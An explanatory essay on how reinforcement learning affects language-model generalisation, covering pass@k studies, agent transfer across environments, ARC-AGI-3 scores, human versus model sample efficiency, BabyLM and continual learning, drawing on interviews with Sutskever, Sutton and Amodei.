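If training only brings out existing abilities, more of it will eventually stop helping. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

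1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

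Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but the starting models solved more problems when both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the starting model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than the trained version did. In another experiment, first-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

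Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the starting model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. Programming tests, which are almost impossible to pass by guessing, gave similar results. Training a model to imitate a stronger one did increase the number of problems it could solve.

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change this. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems from several subjects. It learned to solve some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had, including boxnet, a type of puzzle not in the training data. Gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, and on some mathematics tests pass@k hardly rose or fell below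 its starting level. Cheng and colleagues also found that training increased pass@k on zebra puzzles, in which the solver combines clues to work out who lives where.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A pretrained model was trained on so much mathematics that a correct method is often somewhere among its many attempts, but it has more to learn when the task is an artificial puzzle. Reinforcement learning can then build new skills from steps the model can already do, given enough time and a few early successes.

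GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so the model gets no training signal from problems it never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a few worked solutions could help. In each of three rounds, the model attempted each problem 256 times to identify those at the edge of its ability, a teacher supplied solutions to 20 of them, and reinforcement learning followed. Across five models, average pass@256 on three mathematics tests rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the solutions came from outside the model, this is not evidence that it could have found them alone, but a few dozen examples are far fewer than developers normally use for imitation.

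How much pass@k matters depends on the goal. A firm can't use a model that balances its accounts once in 256 attempts unless the firm can recognise the correct attempt, so raising the success rate to 90% makes the model useful in a way it wasn't before. Whether training adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable matters more to someone who hopes that reinforcement learning will take language models beyond human knowledge, as it did in Go.

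### Training in one environment and testing in another

Mathematics problems involve no tools or reactions from the outside world. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in five simulated environments: an online shop, a search engine, a household, a grid world and a Minecraft-style crafting game. The agents used Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights.

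Harder versions of a familiar task caused little trouble. After practising only the easy shopping tasks, the larger model improved from 17.4% to 77.5% on the hard ones. Moving to another environment was much less successful, as the larger model's results show:

| Training environment | Gain in that environment (points) | Average change in the other four (points) |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shop) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
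| SearchQA (search engine) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained about 41 points on tasks it had trained on and 3.4 points on others, but the effects on other tasks varied widely. Training on SearchQA raised the score in the online shop by 18.5 points, apparently because both tasks depend on choosing good searches. Training on BabyAI cut the shop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the model came to depend on those lists.

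Training on several environments worked better. A model that learned the shop and then the crafting game scored 82.5% on the game, slightly more than a model trained on the game alone, and its shop score barely changed. But training on BabyAI second still lowered the shop score of a model that had learned the crafting game, from 38.3% to 23.0%. Adding an environment can therefore make an agent less general if the agent learns a bad habit there.

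### More environments

The laboratories are betting on thousands of environments, so a study of five can't settle the question. The closest published test is probably *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which uses 400 hand-built environments. Each generates problems, checks the answers and makes the problems harder as the model improves. *RLVE* started with a model that had already had long reinforcement learning. Training on all 400 environments raised its average score on six separate reasoning tests by 3.37 percentage points, while continuing its original training added 0.49 points and used over three times the compute. Using more environments also consistently improved results on new problems.

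This supports Amodei's claim that breadth helps, and suggests that the original training had nearly stopped improving the model. A gain of 3.37 points is modest for 400 environments, although the model had only 1.5 billion weights. The environments are also reasoning problems, not office work.

Other recent studies also found improvements but don't isolate the effect of variety. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion weights in 50, 75 or 85 environments for using software tools. Scores on unseen tool-use tasks rose with each increase in the number of environments. The paper reports diminishing returns because going from 50 to 75 environments raised scores more than going from 75 to 85, but the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10.

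*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) reports that training a Llama model on 20,000 artificial problems, spread across four kinds of programming task, improved its mathematics more than training it on 25,000 real contest problems. The variety of tasks may explain the difference, but the artificial problems may also have suited the model better in other ways. A convincing experiment would keep the number and difficulty of the problems fixed, vary only the number of kinds of task, and test the model on very different work. Researchers would then need to repeat it with a leading model, because larger models may be better at applying what they learn to other tasks.

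### Chollet's definition and ARC-AGI-3

Researchers can also test a finished model on tasks that nobody has prepared it for. The AI researcher François Chollet argued for this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Skill alone is a poor measure because a developer can increase it with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. By this definition, Deep Blue was highly skilled at chess but had little intelligence.

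In simplified form, the credit a system earns for learning a task is

*D* / (*P* + *E*)

where *D* measures how far the task differs from what the system has already met, *P* is the relevant knowledge it started with, and *E* is the experience it needed. Chollet then averages over many tasks. Two systems may reach the same skill, but the one that needed less knowledge and practice gets more credit.

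Chollet's original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. A few examples show how one grid turns into another, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, uses small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, work out how to win, and then plan. The games require no language or specialist knowledge, and human testers could solve them all.

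The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. At launch, it was based on the square of the ratio of human actions to model actions, so a model that took ten times as many actions as a person earned 1% for the level. A very low score can therefore mean either slow progress or complete failure.

The best scores rose remarkably quickly in 2026, according to the Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

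| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software wrapped around a model. The Standard harness is the same for every company, so the Foundation uses its score for comparisons. The Provider Adapter harness includes features that OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's input, which might help the model remember what it discovered earlier in a long game. The two Astra scores come from the same model, with the same weights, on the same day, so the 37-point difference comes from the harness.

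The lower score isn't necessarily more accurate. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers often train agents inside one fixed harness, and proposes varying the harness as well as the tasks. If Astra had learned to rely on OpenAI's memory features, the Standard harness would understate what it can do in normal use. But struggling without those features would itself be a failure to generalise.

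Targeted training could explain some of the rise from March to September. The Foundation doesn't publish the games it uses for these scores, but developers know the format and could build thousands of similar ones. Cheng and colleagues have already included puzzles from the earlier ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in the logic problems they used for training. At first, skill at those puzzles helped little with the ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, but a preview version scored only 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 in March.

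General progress in training agents could also explain much of the rise, because any agent needs to explore, remember and plan. Without details of the training, we can't separate the two explanations using the scores. The scores do rule out the claim that language models can't learn unfamiliar games. In Chollet's terms, though, ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes during a game but not the experience it gained beforehand, so a score near 100% doesn't show that a model learns as efficiently as a person overall. The Foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

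### Sutskever's two students

In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that models did very well on difficult tests while their economic impact was "dramatically behind". He gave the example of a user who asks a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user complains, it fixes that one and brings back the first.

Sutskever offered two possible explanations. One, which he called whimsical, was that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. The other was that researchers choose training tasks with the tests in mind. In pretraining they had little choice to make, because they used all the text they could get. In reinforcement learning they have to decide which environments to build, and they want good scores when the model is released. He thinks they copy the tests inadvertently. If models also generalise poorly, their scores will rise faster than their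 usefulness.

Sutskever described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, learning every technique and solving every available problem. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, but even more extreme, because developers collect every contest problem and then generate more. The second student is also more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

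The experiments on agents fit this account well. A developer who trained a model on close copies of a test could expect a gain like the 41 points Xi and colleagues found in the environments they trained on, while customers with different work might see a gain nearer 3 points. The single-mindedness explanation also has some support. Xi and colleagues used a language model to classify the failures of trained agents, and in every environment more than 10% involved sticking to a mistaken belief without checking it.

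But those experiments used small models, mostly trained in one or two environments. Patel suggested that developers could respond by adding environments that reward good judgement as well as contest results, but asked whether they should instead look for a method that learns more from each environment. The results from *RLVE* suggest that adding environments works to some extent. Sutskever's account doesn't explain how ARC-AGI-3 scores rose so much in six months, unless developers trained heavily on similar games. Usefulness can also lag behind test scores for reasons unrelated to generalisation, such as the need for the local knowledge that Patel emphasises.

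### Sutton on gradient descent

Sutton argues that researchers, not gradient descent, produce good generalisation. He told Patel in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere". He says he knows of very few automatic techniques for promoting transfer, and that modern deep learning uses none of them.

The café example shows what is right about his criticism. Suppose a very simple network has two clues about each expense, whether the payee is a café and whether the amount is under £10. Each clue is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The network's score for "meal" is

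*w*₁ × café + *w*₂ × small

and both weights start at zero. In the firm's 5,000 rows, the two clues always agree, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step and stops at one half each. A £14 café bill then scores one half, exactly between "meal" and "not a meal".

Gradient descent therefore favors some solutions over others. From this starting point, it always divides the weight evenly between the two clues. An even split isn't always right, and here the right weights were 1 and 0. Adding a row with an expensive café bill would correct the mistake, or a researcher could remove the misleading clue.

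The comparisons of imitation with reinforcement learning also support Sutton. Both methods use gradient descent, and Huan and colleagues gave both the same problems, yet imitation damaged the model's other abilities and reinforcement learning mostly improved them. Researchers had to choose the better method, but learning from one's own attempts is a general technique that contains no knowledge of medicine or programming. Their contribution was therefore not the kind of built-in knowledge that the bitter lesson warns against.

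His claim that there is no transfer anywhere is too strong, since training on web search improved shopping and training on mathematics improved programming. He also cited the loss of old skills as evidence. Huan and colleagues' model did lose old skills when it was trained to imitate examples, but Xi and colleagues' agent lost hardly any when it learned the crafting game after the shopping task.

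Patel also objected that coding models increasingly choose designs that programmers like, even though many designs would meet the specification. Sutton replied that people had adjusted the systems until they did so. The published experiments can't test that, because they don't cover how companies develop their coding models. BabyAI supports Sutton more clearly. The agent's score there kept improving while it learned to depend on the lists of valid actions. Nothing in training could have revealed the problem, and researchers found it only because they tested the agent elsewhere.

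## How much less data people need, and why

Narrow transfer is one reason language models seem to need far more training data than people do. A learner's sample efficiency is how little data it needs to reach a given level of skill. Estimates of the gap in sample efficiency between people and models range from almost nothing to a factor of a million, mainly because researchers count different things as data.

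Suppose a new employee learns the firm's forty expense categories from 20 corrected rows, while a network needs 5,000. She needs 250 times less data for this task, but she could already read and knew what a café was. If her childhood counts as training, the network was almost certainly trained on less data than she was.

### Counting words, miles and sights

In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years of 16-hour days, that is about 210 million words, which he rounds to 200 million tokens. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion would be 50,000 times the person's total, and 200 trillion would be a million times.

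Patel's lower estimates come from driving. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel says that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as she has, even counting all 16 years of her earlier life. Those years contain about 93,000 waking hours. According to *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that disputes such comparisons, Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its self-driving software. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times the teenager's total. Waymo's cars have driven themselves only about 200 million miles, or 70 times her total at the same speed. But Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Miles driven are only a rough guide to miles used in training, so Patel's range is plausible for Tesla and less clear for Waymo.

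The word count also has the weakness of comparing learners with very different skills. A leading model can answer questions about law, medicine and programming in dozens of languages, and no amount of schooling would let one person do that. Sutskever told Patel that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but somehow knows it much more deeply. Part of the million-fold gap therefore reflects how much more the model has learned. A fair test would compare the data each needs to learn the same skill.

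Children also see, hear and touch things. Patel estimates that this sensory information would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Treating life as a video gives a similar figure. An hour of video takes up a million tokens of a model's input, and 18 years contain about 105,000 waking hours, so the total is about 105 billion tokens.

The LessWrong post instead counts the data coming from the eyes, which gives a much larger number. It puts the output of one retina at about 10 million bits a second, and adds only 20% for the second eye because the two see nearly the same scene. A child is awake for 200 million seconds before the age of 12, so the total is 2,400 trillion bits. A text collection of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information each, contains 160 trillion bits.

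| What counts as data | A person | A model | Who gets more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, up to adulthood | About 200 million | 10–200 trillion tokens | The model, by 50,000 to 1 million times |
| Words and senses, with sight measured as video | About 100 billion tokens | 10–200 trillion tokens | The model, by 100 to 2,000 times |
| Signals from the eyes, up to age 12 | 2,400 trillion bits | 160 trillion bits of text | The person, by 15 times |

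The two ways of measuring visual input give estimates that differ by a factor of about ten thousand, because the eye sends the brain far more detail than developers put into a video token. Much of that detail is redundant, so a child who stares at a wall for an hour receives billions of bits but learns very little.

Patel replies that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the same argument and recalls that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual. He adds that anyone who counts a child's visual data should also count the pictures and video in a model's training data.

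The argument from blindness seems right. Sample efficiency is about how much data a learner needs, and if a blind child grows up equally intelligent, a sighted child presumably didn't need all the extra visual data. But the count still has to include more than words, because a blind child hears, handles objects and moves around. The gap in total data is probably large, but nobody knows whether it is closer to a factor of a hundred or a hundred thousand.

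### Training on a child's supply of words

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving a model no more words than a child gets. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, roughly what a child has encountered by age 13. A harder track allows 10 million. Since 2025, the organisers have also limited training to the equivalent of ten passes over the text.

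One of the main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the small models did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. On GLUE, a set of tests that includes reading comprehension and inference, they still scored lower than both Llama and people.

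These are the average scores on the language tests, excluding those that measured resemblance to human behaviour:

| Word limit | Best new entry | Best model using the 2024 winner's design | Plain GPT-2 design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 58.4 | 63.0 | 55.4 |
| 10 million | 58.3 | 57.3 | 49.1 |

The new entrants made slight progress with 10 million words and none with 100 million. Changes to the network or the training objective helped most. Many entrants again presented the text in order of difficulty, but this was less effective. In the two text-only tracks, models that used more compute did not reliably score higher. This may not count much against Sutton's argument, because the limit on passes rules out some of the obvious ways to use more compute. Kim and colleagues, who had no such limit, got much better results from a similar amount of text by training many large models.

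Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese to the competition in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best score posted on the English version of BLiMP by early May 2026 was 80.75%.

Wilcox and colleagues (2025), who organised the first challenge, conclude that a model can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in a way that resembles human learning. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) are more sceptical in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*. They find that models trained on realistic corpora generally score below people on tests of syntax, and that training on text resembling what children hear only sometimes helps. They also point out that a child hears each sentence once, while most of the models they reviewed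 were trained on their text three to ten times.

The winning entry of 2024 kept to the word limit, but its training data was only loosely comparable to a child's. About 10% of the text was speech directed at children. A third came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories written by a much larger language model that had been trained on more words than the limit allowed.

*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) adds that with such small datasets, the learner's inductive bias largely determines the result. A good score therefore depends heavily on a lucky choice of network and training method. Still, BabyLM shows that a model can learn much of English grammar without trillions of words. The data gap between people and models must be much smaller for grammar than for factual knowledge and reasoning, which the small models mostly lack.

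### Better starting assumptions

One explanation for why people need less data is that they start with better assumptions. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behaviour is encoded in the genome rather than acquired through clever learning. The genome gives each animal a highly structured brain that can learn very quickly. For example, a spider can build a web soon after birth, and a monkey fears snakes.

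The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections one by one. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it can hold about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes allows a whole byte for each letter.) The brain has 100 to 150 trillion connections, so even one bit per connection would take roughly 20,000 times as much space. Zador concludes that evolution has to compress the wiring into general rules, and he calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck".

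Patel replied to Karpathy that DNA has no room for what pretraining puts into the weights. The same objection applies to Zador's kind of explanation. Patel thinks it more likely that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good internal rewards.

Patel is right about detailed knowledge, but a few rules can specify a lot of structure. The convolutional layer described earlier needed only 448 numbers where a fully connected layer needed 50 million, because it applied the same filters everywhere. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) uses artificial networks to study how a comparatively simple genome could produce a circuit with trillions of connections. A genome could contain something like convolution, along with a tendency to attend to faces or to expect objects to persist.

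Patel's second objection is harder to answer. If pretraining does make up for billions of years of evolution, a pretrained model should learn its next skill as easily as an educated person does. Yet developers hire hundreds of experts to teach a model each new skill, far more help than a programmer needs to learn a new programming language.

An experiment from 2018 shows how much assumptions can matter. The LessWrong post describes how Dubey and colleagues took a simple platform game, in which a player climbs ladders and avoids monsters, and removed the clues that people normally use:

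- They turned meaningful objects into plain blocks.
- They added other blocks as distractions.
- They covered the background with textures, so that players couldn't see which surfaces and ladders they could use.
- They made things that worked the same way look different.
- They rotated the game by 90 degrees, so that gravity pulled sideways.

These changes slowed people down. When the researchers hid the main clues about objects all at once, people took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. Players explored almost at random, and many resorted to memorising sequences of moves. The researchers also tested a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller version of the game. Most of the changes barely affected it because it had never used those clues, but it did get slower when similar things stopped looking alike.

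The experiment shows that people rely heavily on what they already know, but it doesn't show where that knowledge came from. Nobody is born knowing that keys open doors, so players must have learned it in childhood. They did so from a modest amount of data, and that speed also needs explaining. The tenfold slowdown is also much smaller than a thousands-fold gap, although the players kept many other assumptions, such as those about space and about cause and effect.

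If people need less data because they start with good assumptions, developers might be able to give a model some before it reads any text. The post reports an experiment in which Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on 160 million tokens of moving grid patterns. A different hidden rule generated each sequence, so the model had to work out the rule to predict what came next. It then learned language 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than a model that started from random weights. Training first on the patterns even worked better than training first on ten times as much web text. This speedup won't close the gap with people, but it shows that useful assumptions needn't come from evolution or human writing.

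### A better way of learning

Sutskever thinks inherited assumptions explain only some human abilities. He accepts that evolution may have given people a great deal of help with vision and movement. At five, he recalls, he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, despite having spent most of his life in his parents' house. But he doubts that the same explanation works for mathematics and programming. Laid out in steps, his argument is:

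1. People learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably.
2. Neither existed until recently, so evolution cannot have selected people for being good at them.
3. If evolution didn't select for a skill, people inherit no special help with it.
4. People therefore probably have a better general way of learning, or, as he put it to Patel, "just better machine learning, period".

He leaves the third step unstated, and it is the doubtful one. A new skill can draw on old abilities. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, but readers use eyes and a capacity for language that are far older. Mathematics might use inherited abilities to judge quantities and imagine shapes, and programming might use the ability to plan. People also invented both subjects, and would tend to keep the notations and programming languages they found easy to learn.

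Dubey's game is a direct counterexample to the third step. Platform games are newer than programming, and evolution didn't select for the ability to play them. Yet people finished Dubey's in two minutes because it resembled a world they knew, and took ten times as long without that resemblance.

A weaker version of Sutskever's argument still holds. The genome can't contain detailed assumptions about programming, so any inherited help must be general enough to help both hunters and programmers. Assumptions that general are hard to distinguish from a good way of learning, and developers could try to copy either one without repeating hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

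Sutskever only partly explained to Patel what the better method might be. He thinks people have a very robust value function, or internal estimate of how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that she has made a mistake, without waiting to lose the game. A teenager learning to drive can tell how badly she is driving without an examiner scoring every attempt. Sutskever suspects that emotions are part of this value function. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still talk fluently and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks.

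A language model trained with GRPO gets no such guidance until an attempt is over. But Sutskever also says that a value function only makes reinforcement learning faster, and that the same results could be reached without one. He regards poor generalisation as the more basic problem. He says he has many opinions about how to fix it but can't discuss them freely, so they can't be evaluated. He also concedes that copying people may be harder than he hopes if neurons do more computation than researchers think.

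Byrnes proposes a comparison that would better separate the two explanations. An existing general learning algorithm, of any kind, would get the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with unlimited videos and books, and then 30 hours in a real car. If experience were all that a new driver brought to her lessons, the algorithm should then drive as well as she does. Byrnes says no known algorithm can do this, because otherwise somebody would have used it instead of doing what Waymo and Tesla did.

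The post agrees that some ideas are still missing but argues that the size of the network matters too. Tesla's current on-board computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights, which is several thousand times fewer than the number of connections in the brain. The post estimates a roughly 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing system could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied driving. Size probably explains part of the driving gap, because a network too small for its task needs far more data. It explains less of the gap for leading language models, because adding weights to a compute-optimal model can cut its data needs only about eightfold.

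Nobody has run Byrnes's comparison, and it doesn't account for the assumptions a teenager inherits, which the algorithm would lack. If the algorithm failed, Zador could still attribute the failure to those missing assumptions.

### Where pretraining fits

Amodei agreed with Patel that it is puzzling that models need trillions of words when people don't. His explanation is that a person's brain begins with regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs, whereas a language model begins as random weights. He therefore places pretraining somewhere between evolution and what a person learns in a lifetime, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

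This is a more cautious version of Karpathy's description of pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution. It implies that dividing a model's training tokens by a person's lifetime words compares two different things. It would be fairer to compare an educated person with a pretrained model when each is learning something new. Amodei said that models are very good at learning from a long input and that the puzzle probably doesn't matter, though he did not quite make this argument.

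Models often do well on that comparison. The LessWrong post points out that a model can often learn an unfamiliar notation from one example, or use a new programming tool after reading its manual once. Recent scores on ARC-AGI suggest that models can also learn some unfamiliar games within a single input.

But the comparison works only for tasks that fit into the model's input. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a million tokens is about 500 hours, or a month of a person's waking life. That is enough to read a firm's manuals and old messages, but not to match years of training in surgery. A million tokens of video covers only an hour.

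In-context learning also depends on a lot of earlier training. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models had too little data to develop it reliably. They cite research in which the necessary mechanism appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 12 to 25 times the number of words a person encounters by adulthood. Amodei could reply that those tokens stand in for evolution.

### Practice in a learned simulator

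The comparison with people changes again when a system can also practise in a learned model of the game. Like its predecessor MuZero, EfficientZero learns this model as it plays and uses it to plan. It also returns to old moments in its games and uses its latest model to work out what it should have done. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* suggests that EfficientZero would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had played it for two hours.

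EfficientZero is at least as sample-efficient as a person if we count only real play. But Patel says it also plays dozens of simulated games for every step of the real one. If it simulated only 50 moves for each real move, its two hours of real play would come with about a hundred hours of simulated practice.

The LessWrong post gives results for the second version, EfficientZero V2 (2024), on 26 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1, its average was 2.43 and its median 1.29. It did best at games of quick reaction, such as Crazy Climber, where it scored 112,000 against the tester's 36,000. But it beat the tester in only 15 of the 26 games, and in Private Eye, which requires long exploration for rare rewards, it scored about 100 against the tester's roughly 70,000. That fits Dubey's findings, since a person exploring an unfamiliar building already knows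 that doors and clues matter.

Byrnes thinks imagined practice should be included when counting how much data a learner uses. AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself. He says he would still want to know about all 40 million even if only a hundred had used the real rules and the rest had taken place "in its head". A person who replays a game in her head isn't paying attention to anything else, so in people such practice replaces new data rather than adding to it. Another commenter suggested that people might run very fast simulations unconsciously, but Byrnes finds this implausible.

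The imagined games should count when the question is whether machines learn as people do, and by that measure EfficientZero still needs much more practice than a person. An engineer with plenty of compute and few real examples can leave the imagined games out of the count. Learning a simulator is the kind of method that Sutton recommends, because it improves as compute gets cheaper and contains no human knowledge of the game.

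Researchers have extended the idea well beyond Atari. According to the post, Dreamer 4 (2025) learned a simulator of Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then practised only inside that simulator and became the first system to obtain diamonds, which takes thousands of correct steps, without playing the real game while learning. Earlier systems that imitated recorded play had used 100 times as much data and did substantially worse. Minecraft is still a game with fixed rules, and 2,500 hours is a lot of play. Nobody has yet shown a learned simulator that covers as wide a range of work as language models do.

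### Whether the gap matters

Patel himself gives the best reason to think that poor sample efficiency might not matter. It would not be worth training a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer, because she would be old by the time she finished and could then work on only one project at a time. But a company can train a model on that code once and use it in billions of sessions. If teaching a skill costs $5 million and customers use it in 500 million sessions, the training costs one cent per session.

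The LessWrong post goes further and argues that rapid automation could happen even if models stayed 100 times less sample-efficient than people indefinitely. People would keep an advantage only in work that costs more to automate than it pays in wages, and that changes faster than models can adapt. Patel thinks a good deal of work, including software engineering, involves unfamiliar problems every day. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

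The cost can't be spread across customers when only one of them needs the skill, as with the firm's expense categories. A model then has to learn from the few examples that one workplace can provide.

In other cases, such as elections or the hospital with 200 rare-disease patients, the data doesn't exist. Robotics is a less extreme example, because companies can keep recording demonstrations. According to Patel, developers have collected millions of hours of them, and their systems still can't do complex, open-ended work. More demonstrations may eventually be enough.

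People also draw very different forecasts from the gap. Byrnes infers that researchers have yet to find a much better algorithm. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system, based mainly on his views about how much computation the brain does. Yarrow Bouchard, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that AGI isn't close, because nobody knows how to close the gap. Byrnes points out that the two views are compatible, since a very efficient algorithm could still be a long way off. The post rejects both, on the grounds that the known ways to save data are familiar techniques that mostly use more compute.

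If the post is right, cheaper compute will reduce much of the gap, as Sutton would hope. But simulated practice requires a simulator accurate enough to learn from, and 200 patients may be too few to build one. In that case the hospital would still need a learner that starts with good assumptions about disease, whether from its doctors or from the text a model was trained on.

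## Learning on the job

Language models do nearly all their learning before release, whereas a new bookkeeper learns most of a firm's habits on the job and is more useful in her sixth month than in her first. Sutton expects other systems to overtake language models largely for this reason. Amodei suspects that existing methods may make up for most of the gap. He told Patel in early 2026 that Anthropic was also working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it in a year or two.

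Patel also thinks the present arrangement is wasteful. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he estimates that 30 to 50% of a lab's compute goes to running models for customers. Models attempt real tasks and make real mistakes in this work, but hardly any of it improves them.

Sutskever would change the goal. He told Patel that a human being is not an AGI in the usual sense, because a person has a foundation of skills but lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning. He imagines releasing something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little and becomes a programmer or a doctor through trial and error at work. Patel suggested that the aim is then a mind that can learn every job rather than one that can already do every job, and Sutskever agreed. Patel added that if copies of the system could pool what they learned,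 it might still end up able to do every job.

### The big world hypothesis

In 2024, Javed and Sutton named this idea the big world hypothesis. They argued that in most problems the world is far larger than the agent, which can neither observe all of it nor store the right action for every situation. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that if an agent can't compress the workings of the world into its weights, it has to keep deciding what to remember and what to forget. On this view, such an agent will do better by adjusting to the part of the world it is in than by settling on one fixed set of weights.

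Javed and Sutton think the larger agents that cheaper compute allows won't solve the problem, partly because more compute also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which leaves it with more to learn. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting in which an agent of any size is limited, because it is part of its environment.

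*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with the Platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which says that different models converge on a shared representation of reality as they improve. If that is right, an agent with enough varied training might understand the world well enough to start an unfamiliar job without further learning.

Sutton applied his hypothesis to jobs when Patel asked how a system could absorb everything an employee picks up. He said people become useful at work because they encounter their own particular part of the world, which nobody could have anticipated and put into a system beforehand. A worker has to learn what her own colleagues like, rather than what people like on average.

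This combines two problems. The big world hypothesis is about a model's limited capacity, but some information also isn't available before release. A firm's list of forty expense categories takes up about a kilobyte, so any model has room for it, but the firm may keep the list private or may not have written it yet. Even if the Platonic hypothesis were true, a general understanding of reality wouldn't reveal that list. The case for learning after release is therefore stronger than the case for the big world hypothesis. But neither problem shows that the learning has to change the model's weights, because one job involves only a small part of the world, and a model might hold that part in its input.

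### Learning within the input

In-context learning is fast, and a single example is often enough. Its main drawback is its memory use. To avoid reprocessing its whole input for every new token, a transformer stores keys and values for each token it has already processed. When it processes later tokens, it uses the keys to find relevant material and then reads the corresponding values. Engineers call this store the KV cache.

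Patel's example is Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. It has 80 layers, and each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values for every token. Each key or value is a list of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes:

80 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 kilobytes per token

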